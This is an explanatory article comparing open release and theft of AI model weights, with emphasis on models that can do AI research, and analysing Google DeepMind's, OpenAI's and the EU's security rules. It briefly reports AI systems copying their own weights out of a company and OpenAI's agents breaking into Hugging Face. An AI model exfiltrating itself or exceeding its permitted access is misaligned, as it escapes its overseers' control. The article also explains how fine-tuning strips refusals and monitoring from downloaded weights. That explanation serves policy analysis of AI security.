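# Open release and theft of model weights as routes by which AI research capability spreads

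## How model weights leave a developer, and why research ability matters

The weights of an AI model are the numbers it learns in training. A language model such as Claude, or one of the models behind ChatGPT, consists of an architecture, which is the fixed plan of the network, and a very large file of weights. Anyone with the weights and enough hardware can run the model and modify it. Many leading developers therefore keep the weights on servers they control. Weights can leave a developer's control either when the developer publishes them for anyone to download, as OpenAI did with its gpt-oss models in 2025, or when someone steals them.

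Some safety policies, and many arguments about them, treat the publication and theft of model weights as the same event. In both cases, the new holder can remove the developer's safeguards, and the developer cannot revoke their access. The comparison matters more as models learn to do AI research, because a model with that skill helps its holder build a better one.

### Hosted access and possession

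Most people who use a leading model don't have access to its weights. They send text to the developer's servers and get text back, which is called hosted access. The developer can then add safeguards: training the model to refuse certain requests, filtering inputs and outputs, monitoring for misuse, and controlling who has an account.

*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) explains how someone who holds the weights can escape each part of this arrangement. Filters are separate programs, so the holder can leave them out. Refusals are trained into the weights, but the holder can remove them by fine-tuning, which means further training on a chosen set of examples. People have already done this to thousands of published text models. Casper and colleagues conclude that enough fine-tuning on enough data defeats any such safeguard,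 so technical protections can at best make removal laborious. Monitoring and account control also stop working, because the holder doesn't need the developer's server to run the model.

Once a model's weights leave its developer, the developer loses the power to take the model back. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, outside evaluators found that the new version flattered users to excess and encouraged self-harm, and the company went back to the earlier version. OpenAI can't do the same with gpt-oss-120b, whose weights people were downloading more than three million times a month when Casper and colleagues wrote. Users find prompts that get past the refusals of both closed and open models, but a developer that still runs the server can patch the weaknesses it finds.

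A model's weights are worth stealing because running a model costs far less than making one. RAND (2024), an American research organisation, cites reported training costs of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Anyone who wanted to reproduce such weights would need the data, computing power and algorithmic improvements that went into them. According to RAND, someone who already has the weights needs only the model's architecture and the computing power to run it. RAND put the cost of that computing power at less than half a cent per thousand tokens, or about 750 words. The architecture is harder to protect than the weights, and a thief might work it out from the structure of the weights file. These are 2024 prices, and running costs matter differently for AI research, as discussed below.

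### Release, theft and leak

Two questions sort the ways in which weights change hands. Did the developer consent? And how many people receive them?

| | A few recipients | Anyone who wants them |
|---|---|---|
| The developer consents | Private sharing, for instance with a partner company | Open-weight release |
| The developer does not consent | Theft | Leak |

An open-weight release, or release for short, is the developer's deliberate publication of the weights. Theft is the taking of unpublished weights without consent, whether by an intruder or an insider. A leak makes unpublished weights public without the developer's consent. By 2024, RAND could cite at least one case, arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time had leaked irreversibly. These categories can overlap. A thief who posts stolen weights online causes a leak, as does a trusted partner who posts weights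 the developer shared privately.

Two related cases do not fit neatly into this scheme. RAND counts distillation as a method of attack. An outsider trains a second model to imitate the first by using the first model's answers, but the original weights never leave the developer. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (Clymer, Duan and colleagues, 2025) considers an AI system that copies its own software out of the company. This also happens without consent, but there may be no human thief.

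### The claim of equivalence

A foreign laboratory with its own data centre can do the same things with a given model whether it downloaded the weights from a public site or bribed an engineer to copy them. What it can make the model do depends only on the weights, its hardware and the skill of its staff, which are the same in both cases. It can delete the filters, train away the refusals and work unobserved for as long as it likes. The developer cannot cut off access, because the laboratory runs the model on its own hardware and doesn't need an account.

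In its strongest form, the claim that release and theft are equivalent is that, for any one recipient, both remove the safeguards, the monitoring and the power to revoke access. Research on both routes supports this. RAND, writing about theft, stressed that abuse "without restrictions or monitoring" becomes feasible once thieves have the weights. The holder Casper and colleagues describe has the same freedoms after downloading them.

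If a model is so dangerous that a company must guard it against thieves, it seems the company should not publish it. Guarding one copy of a model that is already public achieves nothing, as RAND notes when it excludes published models from its study. RAND adds that the decision to publish should depend on whether a model's risks justify controlling access at all.

But the words "for any one recipient" carry a lot of weight. They leave open several points on which the two routes may still differ:

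- The number of recipients. A release puts the weights within reach of everyone with the hardware to use them, while a thief may keep them to himself.
- Public knowledge. Everybody learns of a release. A thief can copy the file and leave the original untouched, so that, as SecurityWeek noted when it covered RAND's study, the owner may never know.
- The choice of timing. A developer decides when to publish and may do it in stages, starting with partial access. It does not choose the day of a theft, or which model the thief will take.
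- Testing beforehand. Before a release the developer can train its own model towards harmful ability, to see what others could get out of it. A stolen model leaves in whatever state of testing it happens to be.
- What comes with the weights. A published model may arrive with documentation and a licence, a stolen one with training code from the same network. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) treats research know-how as a separate problem for security, since it is spread over source code, documents, conversations and the heads of employees.

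### Why AI research is a special case

A model that can explain how to make a nerve agent is directly dangerous because its holder can act on the answer. Any harm from skill at AI research is indirect and comes from the stronger model that the research produces. *When AI Builds AI*, a paper from CSET, a policy centre at Georgetown University, defines AI research and development as scientific and engineering work "that improves the capabilities of AI systems". Google DeepMind, which has its own capability level for this ability, describes the danger as the "unsafe attainment or proliferation of other powerful AI models".

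A model can therefore end up doing more damage than it was capable of on the day it left the developer. Clymer and colleagues argue that the stakes of proliferation rise because leaked systems can keep improving. They also describe a thief who uses stolen software to build more powerful AI without first assembling a workforce of talented human researchers. The weights would give a group that has money and computers the research ability it lacks.

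Clymer and colleagues set out two thresholds for how capable a model would have to be. A laboratory reaches the first when doing without AI agents would reduce its productivity more than laying off half of its software engineers and researchers. Agents reach the second when they can raise themselves, or other systems, to catastrophic capabilities quickly (within a year, for example), with "little compute" and help from no more than a handful of people with generic technical skills. Catastrophic capabilities are those sufficient to disrupt key government institutions or kill tens of millions of people. Agents might improve by refining their own algorithms and so getting better at refining them, or models might generate training data, learn from it and then generate better data. Clymer and colleagues call both ideas speculative and allow that AI may never cross the second threshold.

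The phrase "little compute" needs a closer look. Clymer and colleagues define it as less than a hundred times what developers at the frontier use for training. That is a generous ceiling. A model that needed fifty times the training budget of the largest companies would still cross the threshold, and it would be no use for the purpose to a gang with a few rented servers. For the nerve agent, being able to run the model is enough. AI research also takes experiments and training runs, so the recipients to worry about are mainly those with large amounts of hardware, a short list that includes some governments and rival companies. (How much a given model needs is a separate matter, and it varies a good deal.)

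Research skill is also hard to remove from a model before release. For some dangers, a developer can filter the relevant material out of the training data. Casper and colleagues report that this has substantially reduced models' knowledge of biological threats, though not in every attempt. They leave open whether filtering can work for harmful abilities that are closely tied to useful ones, such as hacking, where attack and defence draw on the same knowledge. AI research ability looks at least as hard to filter out, because much of the work is programming and few people would use a model that could not program.

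None of this shows that proliferation is bad. Clymer and colleagues grant that it may strengthen defences against misuse, spread the benefits of AI and reduce the concentration of power, and they do not claim to know whether attackers or defenders have the advantage. But where models can rapidly improve to the point of causing extreme catastrophes, they want caution until someone has shown that society can withstand such attacks, and they ask developers to have security that would stop well-resourced attackers and insiders.

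RAND's scale of five security levels, SL1 to SL5, is the usual measure of protection against weight theft. RAND sorted attackers into five classes by their resources and skill, and each level is the protection a company needs against one class. An SL1 system can stop amateurs at most. SL3 is meant to stop cybercrime syndicates and insiders, according to *Security*, a talk on the website of the research group FAR.AI. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) describes the top level as a posture that "could plausibly thwart top-priority operations" by the world's most capable hacking institutions. The scale does not apply to weights that a developer releases openly.

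### What closed models can do now

Anthropic, the developer of Claude, publishes the most detailed figures on AI research by AI. In September 2026 it said that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development as of August, up from less than 1% in February. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains the scale behind the figure. The research institute Epoch AI devised the scale, which runs from no AI involvement to full autonomy. At "leads", the last level before full autonomy, the model completes most of a task from a high-level prompt while a human supervises. Anthropic found no part of the work in which Claude was fully autonomous.

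Claude now leads 26% of Anthropic's internal AI research and development work, up from under 1%, according to the company's own assessment. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 described the method in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026). Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from internal records, Claude investigated how staff and AI had carried them out, and a separate Claude model assigned the grades. The upward trend is probably real, since lenient grading alone is unlikely to explain so large a rise, but the 26% figure is less trustworthy because Anthropic and its own models did the assessment.

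OpenAI says it is "making strong progress" towards an AI researcher model by March 2028, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. Outsiders cannot check such statements with public benchmarks alone. Benchmarks show a good deal about what a model can do, but according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, they cannot show how much AI speeds up AI development. Measuring that speedup requires direct evidence from inside the companies.

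The newest evidence comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models and spent eleven weeks inside Anthropic with access to internal data and staff. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published on 5 November 2026, examines how much AI speeds up the company's work. The Indian Express reports that scores on Anthropic's own index of benchmarks have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain this. It attributes about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI, with a good deal of uncertainty.

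Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) relays several of METR's considerable caveats. METR says the true speed-up could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times, the index may overstate the models' abilities because it covers tasks that are easy to check, and progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. Employees guessed in informal polls that the latest model made them up to twelve times as fast, but METR considered this very weak evidence. Researchers at Anthropic told METR that they use the models mostly as assistants, though METR saw signs that fully autonomous work will soon matter more.

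METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the company's mid-July models was low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Ajeya Cotra of METR went further, saying that from her reading of the report, the threshold of "dramatic acceleration" looks already crossed (quoted by thezvi in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*).

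The public evidence suggests that such weights, if obtained today, would be a powerful aid to an existing research team but not a replacement for one. The idea that a thief could use them to do AI research without any human researchers is still a forecast. Hardware would also limit the gain. About 30,000 agents were at work at any one time on Anthropic's main internal platform in August, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*, and a new holder of the weights would have to find the machines to run its own. The models behind the speed-up that METR measured are also unreleased, so for now others could obtain them only through theft or a leak.

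Anthropic is guarding information about its AI development as well as its weights. It kept most of the evidence that METR had found most informative out of the published assessment. In a statement carried by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), its co-founder Sam McCandlish said that an exact account of what drives the speed-up in that development "risks handing out a roadmap for others to go faster".

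## Google DeepMind's security levels and their exception for open release

Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* covers the company's most capable models. Version 3.1, dated 17 April 2026, recommends strict security for those that can do AI research, but reserves Google's right to publish them. It calls for stronger protection for AI research capabilities than for weapons or hacking capabilities.

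### The two research thresholds

The framework centres on critical capability levels, abilities at which a model could pose a heightened risk of severe harm unless Google takes measures. To find them, Google identifies the main ways a model could lead to severe harm and the minimum abilities each would require. When a model reaches a level, Google applies security measures, which keep people from copying or altering the weights, and deployment measures, such as refusal training, monitoring and identity checks, which limit what users can do with the model.

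Google defines two levels of AI research capability. A model is at "acceleration level 1" once people have used it to speed up AI development so much that progress is "substantially accelerating from historical rates". Google recommends security level 3 here, which may include measures that stop anyone from accessing the weights alone, harden the company's systems and block the copying of data. It recommends this level because a hostile group with unrestricted access could get significantly further towards stronger models and other dangerous abilities. A theft might therefore do possibly lasting damage to society's ability to adapt to powerful AI and govern it.

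"Automation level 1" is a much higher bar, requiring a model that "can fully automate the work of any team of researchers at Google" that is trying to improve AI, for about the same total cost. Google recommends security level 4, which may add isolation of the weights and better protection of the data centre. Google argues that anyone with unrestricted access to such a model and enough computing power could quickly reach abilities far beyond those in its other critical levels. That could be catastrophic without an effective defence against rapidly improving and perhaps superhuman systems in hostile hands. Google wants exceptional security at this level even if it substantially reduces innovation.

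The numbers follow RAND's scale, on which level 4 is the second highest. Google adopts RAND's goals for each level but not its specific measures, and it proposes the levels as a minimum for the whole field. For the other dangers it recommends "2+", which is RAND's level 2 with added protection against insiders and well-resourced non-state groups.

| Critical capability level | Recommended security | Main considerations |
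|---|---|---|
| Help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks | 2+ | Some defences are hard to build, but the people who would gain most are unlikely to be strong thieves |
| Help with cyberattacks | 2+ | States may want the model, but defenders can adapt after a theft |
| Harmful manipulation (exploratory) | 2+ | Harm comes more slowly, and society can defend itself |
| AI research, acceleration | 3 | The weights speed progress to stronger models, but do less without the systems around them |
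| AI research, automation | 4 | The holder could soon pass all the other levels |

Google's argument for both research levels starts from "unrestricted access", which someone who downloads published weights has as much as a thief does. The passage on acceleration goes straight from what unrestricted access would allow to the effects of exfiltration, Google's word for theft. The same reasoning applies to publication, because it doesn't depend on how someone obtained the weights. Google nearly makes this connection when it explains why security matters for models that could help with weapons or hacking, writing that "the release or unauthorized modification of model weights" may let people remove the safeguards. Google may have meant a leak by "release", but a deliberate release exposes the weights just as much.

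Google reasons differently about biological weapons. It thinks level 2+ is enough for them partly because the people who would gain most from the model have low or medium resources and are unlikely to break into Google. This reasoning applies only to theft, since the same people could download a published file. The modest security level therefore doesn't show how dangerous a release would be.

For AI research, the difference between open release and theft is smaller, because anyone who holds the weights also needs "adequate computational resources", and the groups with that much hardware are the most likely to be able to steal them. Open release would still give the weights to companies that own large data centres but would never break the law to get them.

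### The clause on open release

Google decides whether a model's remaining risk is acceptable before developing the model further or deploying it. For a model at one of the research thresholds, one of the conditions concerns security. Google can meet this condition by raising protection to the recommended level, by judging the existing protection adequate (for example, because it matches or exceeds what others apply to similar models), or by judging that "the benefits of the open release of model weights outweigh the risks".

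Google uses the same words for weapons, hacking and manipulation, and for a lower tier of "tracked" levels that mark significant rather than severe harm. It has no stricter version for automation. It also does not list which benefits count or say by how much they must exceed the risks. Google concedes that its assessments will often be partly subjective because the science of AI risk assessment is young, and it invokes the principle that a measure should be proportionate to the risk it addresses.

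The clause applies only to security. A general release to the public also counts as an external deployment, so Google must separately find that its deployment measures have reduced the risk of severe harm to an acceptable level. At a critical level, this requires a safety case, a structured argument that someone else can assess. Google's governance body must accept the case before Google releases the model.

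That second condition would be hard to meet with public weights. Google's possible safeguards include monitoring, auditing, limits on what the model can do and training the model to behave as intended. Someone who runs a copy on private hardware can undo the training and ignore the rest. Google also tells its assessors to consider how likely people are to circumvent or deactivate the safeguards, and some people certainly will if the model is published. The assessors must also consider the scope of the deployment, since Google notes that small, private deployments may pose substantially less risk than large or public ones.

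For weapons and hacking, Google can also approve a release if another company's public model is just as capable and has weaker safeguards, since one more release then probably adds little risk. Google's corresponding list of factors for AI research omits this comparison. Both lists are only examples, so its staff could still raise the point for AI research.

If Google wanted to publish a model that could replace any of its own research teams, the safety case could not rely on refusals or monitoring. It would have to show that the model is very unlikely to cause severe harm, whoever uses it, or that the world's defences are good enough to cope. The deployment condition therefore still requires Google to consider whether the model is safe to release, a question the open-release clause seemed to let it skip.

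### Whether level 4 and publication can both be right

Publishing a model's weights ends their secrecy, so the clause has to offer a choice between guarding the weights and releasing them. Google's measures also protect against unauthorized changes, which remains useful after release because a tampered master copy would reach everyone who downloads it. The remaining question is whether the facts that call for level 4 could also justify a release.

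A developer can arguably spend heavily on preventing the theft of model weights and still consistently allow their open release, because release has benefits to weigh against the harm. Theft and release may do the same harm, but only release brings wide benefits. Outside researchers can study a published model, companies can build on it, and defenders can use it. A thief who keeps the weights private gives the public none of these benefits.

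The appropriate security level can also change over time. Google warns that the outcome of automation could be catastrophic "if there is no effective way of defending" against the systems that follow, so the reason for level 4 would weaken if such a defence appeared. Google also says it may adjust a recommended level if a model can do nothing meaningfully different from public models with weaker protection. The same weights might therefore warrant level 4 this year and publication two years later under the same principles.

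Google says its security measures will protect society only if all relevant organisations provide similar protection, and it calls its recommended security levels "of limited social utility" unless the entire field applies them. For the automation threshold, it says that the field as a whole must adopt level 4. If a careless rival loses an equivalent model, Google's security protects the company's investment but not much else. On a related principle, the European Union's code for AI developers ends a security duty once a comparable model is public.

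But the caveat is also a reason to object to the clause. If protection works only when every developer takes part, one company can undo it for all of them by publishing its weights. Google asks every developer to take on the burden of level 4, but leaves itself free to decide on a release that would make the others' efforts largely pointless. If a competitor had spent years isolating the weights of an equivalent model, a hostile government would no longer need to steal them once Google released its own.

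Weighing the benefits is awkward too. While no defence exists, it is hard to think of a benefit that would outweigh what Google itself calls a possible catastrophe. Once a good defence exists, Google could lower the security level for that reason alone and wouldn't need a special clause for publication. The clause matters only when defences are partial and the benefits are large enough to justify release.

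That middle ground may be wide at the acceleration level. The feared harm is that capability spreads faster and society loses control of it, which is serious but comes in degrees, and the benefits of a useful public model might justify some of it. At the automation level, the middle ground looks very narrow. The framework is coherent as a procedure, but Google's stated reason for level 4 supports publication only after the danger has shrunk, and the clause omits that limit. Adding a sentence that makes publication at the automation level conditional on a proven defence would fix most of the problem.

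### Workflows and defenders

Google gives two arguments that bear on how far theft and release differ, though it makes neither of them for that purpose.

One reason Google gives for stopping at level 3 for acceleration is that the weights are worth less by themselves. It expects faster AI progress to come from "systems of models integrated with workflows, rather than the model alone". A research company also has code for running experiments, stores of past results, a large stock of hardware and people who know what to try next, so someone who has only the weights has only part of the system. Google reasons that tighter security would cost a lot and protect something of reduced value.

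Google's definition of the threshold fits this view. A model reaches the acceleration level through what people have done with it, and Google may judge this from its own rate of progress as well as from tests. The same weights might not speed up research at another organization for months. Anthropic's researchers told METR that they use their models mostly as assistants, and someone who copied the weights would not get that working arrangement with them.

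This argument implies that weights are worth less to both a thief and a downloader. The two cases differ here only because a thief may get more than the weights. An intruder with enough network access to copy the model might also copy the tools around it, and an insider takes know-how with him. A company that publishes weights chooses what to include and can keep its research software private. A release of weights alone could therefore help a rival's research less than a thorough theft would.

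However, publication lets many people work on a model at once and share the tools they build for it. Google says it does not expect other groups to put significantly more effort into AI research than it does, so it trusts evidence from its own work when it assesses these thresholds. That assumption is fair for any one thief but less safe for the combined effort of everyone who downloads a model, some of whom may find uses for it that Google missed.

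The workflow argument also weakens as models become more capable, and Google doesn't repeat it for automation. A model that can do the job of any research team could probably rebuild much of the missing workflow, given enough hardware.

The other argument is that automated cyber-defence and social adaptation can follow a theft. Google therefore recommends only level 2+ for a model that greatly helps cyberattackers and thinks stronger, costlier security is unwarranted, though it says such a model might interest well-resourced states. It does not make this argument about AI research models, and it fears that the theft of one would weaken society's ability to adapt.

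A plausible reason for the difference is that a stolen hacking model has more or less fixed abilities, so defenders can run a similar model on their own software, find the same holes and patch them. A stolen research model leads to successors that defenders have never seen, possibly in several fields at once, so they have no list of holes to patch.

In its argument about hacking, Google assumes that defenders find out about the theft, but a theft can go unnoticed. A release is public and gives defenders the same model as the attackers, so adapting should be easier after a release than after a secret theft (what defenders gain in practice is discussed below, with the model GLM-5.2). This advantage is doubtful for AI research. Governments and companies could use public weights to keep pace with a hostile laboratory, but they would do so by speeding up their own AI research. More groups would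 then be making stronger models quickly, which is close to what Google wanted to prevent.

### OpenAI's self-improvement levels

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks the same ability under the name "AI self-improvement". The framework has two thresholds, High and Critical, and no clause for balancing the benefits of publishing weights against the risks.

OpenAI rates a model High if its effect equals giving every OpenAI researcher an assistant as capable as a very good mid-career research engineer, compared with how those researchers worked in 2024. It rates a model Critical if the model can recursively improve itself, which OpenAI equates with fully automated AI research. A model meets this definition if it is an agent with superhuman ability as a research scientist, or if it produces a generation of progress, such as the step from o1 to o3, in a fifth of the time needed in 2024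 and that pace lasts for several months. OpenAI gives four weeks as an example of the shortened time, which implies about twenty weeks in 2024.

For models with High self-improvement ability, OpenAI's only specific requirement is security controls, including strict limits on access, several layers of defence, round-the-clock monitoring and outside audits. These controls are meant to keep the weights out of the wrong hands, so publishing the weights would defeat them. Unlike Google, which uses RAND's scale, OpenAI does not tie its controls to a class of attacker. For High ability in biology or hacking, OpenAI also lists safeguards against misuse that must be in place before anyone outside the company can use the model. Before deploying any High model, OpenAI must also sufficiently minimise the risk of severe harm.

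At Critical, OpenAI is to halt further development until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard, so the question of publishing the model hardly arises before then.

Google's concern here is that a threat actor will get hold of the model, while OpenAI's is that research will move so fast that its own oversight no longer works, up to the loss of human control over the system. A company worried mainly about losing control internally has less reason to write rules about who else may hold the weights.

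OpenAI mentions publishing weights in three places. It says that tests should match the access attackers will have, for instance by including fine-tuning if it is going to release the weights. It counts the release of an existing model's weights as a change that can call for a new assessment. It also lists weight release among the access conditions that it might vary from one user to another. These passages treat publication as a demanding form of deployment, but they don't settle whether a High research model's weights may be released, a question that Google's clause does address, though loosely. OpenAI's demand for strictly limited access could be read as a ban on release, or as applying only while the weights are secret.

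Under a separate clause, OpenAI may adjust the safeguards it requires of itself in an area if another developer releases a High or Critical system there without comparable safeguards. It must first rigorously confirm that this has happened. It must also judge that the adjustment does not meaningfully raise the overall risk, publicly acknowledge the change, keep its own safeguards "more protective than the other AI developer", and share information that supports this.

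That last condition matters most when the rival has published its weights. OpenAI could then loosen the safeguards on its hosted model considerably and still be more protective than the rival. But if it released its own weights, it would give up the same monitoring and power to cut people off, and would struggle to claim that it was protecting anyone better. Removing dangerous material from the training data first might support that claim in other areas, but is unlikely to work for research ability. Read literally, the condition therefore lets OpenAI loosen its safeguards in response to a rival's open release, but not release its own weights. Google's comparison with other developers is less demanding, since its security only has to match theirs.

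It is unclear how much any of this binds OpenAI. An internal safety group makes recommendations, but the company's leadership decides and can act without the group. The board of directors may reverse the leadership's decision. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an online critique, describes the structure as more sensible than before but says the sections on safeguards generally set no level of assurance, so the framework "isn't much of a commitment".

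### The promised revision

In August 2026, OpenAI said in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it would "evolve" its Preparedness Framework to bring its new safeguards together across training and deployment. The company had just dealt with a break-in at the AI company Hugging Face by OpenAI's own agents, and with early signs that its model Astra might reach the Critical level in hacking. OpenAI was preparing another version of the framework, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026).

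That version does not seem to have appeared by the end of November. In late September, OpenAI wrote in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that it was still "working on a framework to codify these practices". It was also still using the existing scale on 5 November, when it rated a new model Critical, up from High for the model's predecessor, according to CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*. Two weeks later it published *Managing frontier AI risk*, an account of its safeguards from training to deployment.

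Those safeguards suit models that OpenAI hosts. For models in public use, the company relies on the model's trained behaviour, classifiers that block dangerous requests and later investigation of suspicious accounts, according to the Japanese news report *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (日本時事新聞, 2026). None of these measures would restrict someone who had downloaded the weights.

Astra was also the first real test of the Critical rating, though for hacking rather than self-improvement. OpenAI paused part of its training for two weeks and held back its largest planned run. By 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* had confirmed the rating and described stronger safeguards for the model's release. The demand to halt therefore led to a partial pause while the company worked out what the Critical standard should be. The same might happen with self-improvement. OpenAI wrote that "Fully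 autonomous RSI [recursive self-improvement] is not happening today", in a post quoted by Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks, urges to set global rules*.

On 30 November OpenAI proposed industry-wide limits on how far AI may surpass human abilities, according to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026). The first limit would depend on whether developers can reliably monitor a model's behaviour. Developers can monitor the copies they run but not those that other people have downloaded, so the proposal would need a further rule for open weights. Business Today reports that OpenAI wants talks on international standards to cover both open and closed models.

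Kumari's *OpenAI urges caution as AI development shows signs of self-improvement* reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has said voluntary policies could eventually have to become widely mandated standards. He named OpenAI's framework and Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy. Mandatory standards would address Google's complaint that its security levels achieve little unless everyone adopts them. They would also call Google's open-release clause into question, because a company bound to the same level 4 as its rivals could hardly exempt itself.

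## The European code that ends a security duty once a comparable model is public

Google's framework leaves the company to weigh the benefits of publishing a model's weights against the risks. The European Union's code of practice links release to theft more directly, because a developer no longer has to protect a model from thieves once the public can download a better one.

The rule is in the Safety and Security chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, which the European Commission published on 10 July 2025. Independent experts drafted the Code to help developers comply with the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI.

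### Whom the Code binds, and against which thieves

Companies choose whether to sign the Code. Signatories can use it to show that they comply with the Act, though following it is not conclusive proof. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral have signed, according to Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026). The Act itself requires developers of the most advanced models to secure them, so a developer of such models that doesn't sign has to find another way to show that it secures them.

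The security chapter covers only models with "systemic risk", meaning large-scale risks specific to capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes such risk in any model whose training took more than 10^25 floating point operations, a measure of computing work. In a statement in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the experts who chaired the drafting assumed that only about 5 to 15 developers would have these duties. Publishing a model under an open licence excuses its developer from some paperwork unless the model has systemic risk, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Code of Practice Explorer*.

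Signatories commit to enough security to keep the risks from "unauthorised releases, unauthorised access, and/or model theft" acceptable. Each company states which attackers it means to stop, and these must include outside groups and insiders. The Code describes the outside group as roughly equal to ten experienced professionals with major attack infrastructure but no prior access to the company, who spend several months and up to €1 million on the operation. Insiders include disgruntled employees, planted spies and AI models that copy their own weights out, and the definition also covers accidental leaks.

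This is close to SL3 on RAND's scale. The Code mentions RAND's study as relevant guidance but doesn't require any of its levels. It doesn't name states as attackers, but signatories must add any other attackers they expect, given their models' current and future capabilities. A developer whose model could replace a research team would find it hard to justify leaving out governments.

The measures are fairly conventional and include a register of every device that holds the weights, encryption, background checks, limits on how fast data can leave, and isolated environments for running models. A company may substitute other measures that achieve the same objectives.

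Other parts of the Code cover deliberate release. Before placing a model on the market, a signatory must assess its systemic risks and find them acceptable. Its safeguards must be robust enough against attacks such as fine-tuning, given how the signatory plans to distribute the model. The Code suggests, among other measures, not releasing the weights publicly at first. A signatory that discovers a theft of weights must report it within five days to the AI Office, the Commission body that supervises these models.

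### When protection may stop

The Code exempts a model from the security commitment if its capabilities "are inferior to the capabilities of at least one model" whose weights anyone can download. For any other model, the commitment lasts until its weights are public or securely deleted.

Read strictly, the Code ends the security duty only when a single public model is better than the developer's own, not merely comparable. A developer presumably can't point to one public model that is better at programming and another that is better at biology. Under the Code's glossary, such comparisons concern a single version of each model, so a company that keeps a special version for its own research should judge that version separately from the one it sells.

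A model's release can end a signatory's duty to guard its weaker models no matter who publishes it, even a company that never signed the Code. The wording also doesn't require the owner's consent. Read literally, it means that if a thief posted the best closed model online, the victim would no longer have to guard those weights, and other signatories would no longer have to guard anything weaker. Companies would still have commercial reasons to protect their models.

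### The argument from marginal risk

The Code doesn't explain the exemption. The obvious reason is marginal risk, the risk that a release or theft adds beyond what existing models and tools already allow. Someone who steals a model gains little if he could have downloaded a better one for free. Google reserves the right to adjust its security levels on similar grounds, and OpenAI compared gpt-oss with other open models before releasing it (discussed below).

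The exemption may also be meant to limit the chapter's scope. The chairs warned that hundreds of models might pass the Act's computing threshold within a few years, and they wanted the duties to cover only risks specific to the frontier. A model that is worse than one anyone can download is no longer at the frontier, even if a thief could still misuse it.

On the marginal-risk view, stolen weights are valuable to the extent that they are better than the best public ones. Every strong open release therefore makes older closed models less worth stealing and gives thieves a reason to concentrate on the newest models, including those that companies haven't yet launched.

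The marginal-risk argument for release has a known weakness, because the baseline keeps moving. If every developer compares its model only with the last one published, each release can look harmless while the total increase in danger is large. The Code's exemption mostly avoids this problem because it covers only security. A developer can stop guarding an outdated model without assessing the risk of publishing it, but must still make that assessment before publishing.

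A rival may still learn from an outdated model how a leading company builds its models, though losing an outdated model is less serious than losing a frontier one.

### How far ahead a thief would be

The size of a thief's lead depends partly on the open-weight lag, which is how far the best open-weight model trails the best closed one in time. Epoch AI estimated the lag using its Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. The lag was four months for 1 January to 28 May 2026, up from an average of three months between January 2023 and October 2025. On average, the best closed model was 8 points ahead on the index (90% confidence interval 7 to 11), about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

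For each day, Epoch AI took the best open-weight model and looked for the most recent date on which the leading model at the time was not significantly better. This test is lenient because the open model has to come out ahead in only 5% of simulated re-estimates of the scores. When Epoch AI required the open model's estimated score to be strictly higher, the lag grew to six months. The stricter test is closer to the Code's wording, which exempts a model only if it is inferior to the public one.

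We can turn the lag into a lead using task horizons. A model's task horizon is the length of task, measured by the time a skilled person needs, that it completes half the time. If horizons grow exponentially, the stolen model's horizon exceeds that of the best free model by a factor of

2^(lag ÷ doubling time).

If the best free model lags the stolen one by four months and the doubling time is also four months, the stolen model could handle tasks twice as long. For example, it could handle tasks that take a person sixteen hours if the free model could handle tasks of eight. This ratio depends heavily on the doubling time, which METR has estimated at 89 days for the period since 2024 and about seven months for 2019 to 2025.

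| Open-weight lag | Doubling every 89 days | Doubling every 4 months | Doubling every 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 2.6 | 2.0 | 1.5 |
| 6 months | 4.1 | 2.8 | 1.8 |
| 8 months | 6.7 | 4.0 | 2.2 |

The last row adjusts for bias in public benchmarks. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, found that these benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two, so a measured gap of four months would actually be nearly eight. Epoch AI warns that open-weight models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, plausibly because their developers tune them more for the public ones.

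The calculation assumes that a lag measured on a general index also holds for task horizons, and that open and closed models improve at the same steady rate. It also assumes that the thief takes the best model on the market and can run it immediately. Epoch AI points out that leading companies don't always release their most capable models, so a thief who stole an unreleased model could get a larger lead than the table shows.

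The weakest assumption is that a task horizon measures research ability. A model that can complete tasks twice as long won't necessarily double a laboratory's output, because the laboratory may be short of hardware or good ideas. Google also expects weights to be worth less without the workflows around them. The factors are a rough guide to how much more work a thief could delegate, and a poorer guide to how much faster the thief's research would go.

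### Whether a few months matter more for AI research

Someone who steals a hacking model loses the technical advantage it gives him once an equally good model is publicly available, although he may have done a lot of damage by then. If he steals a model that can do AI research, he may already have used it to build a successor, which could preserve his advantage.

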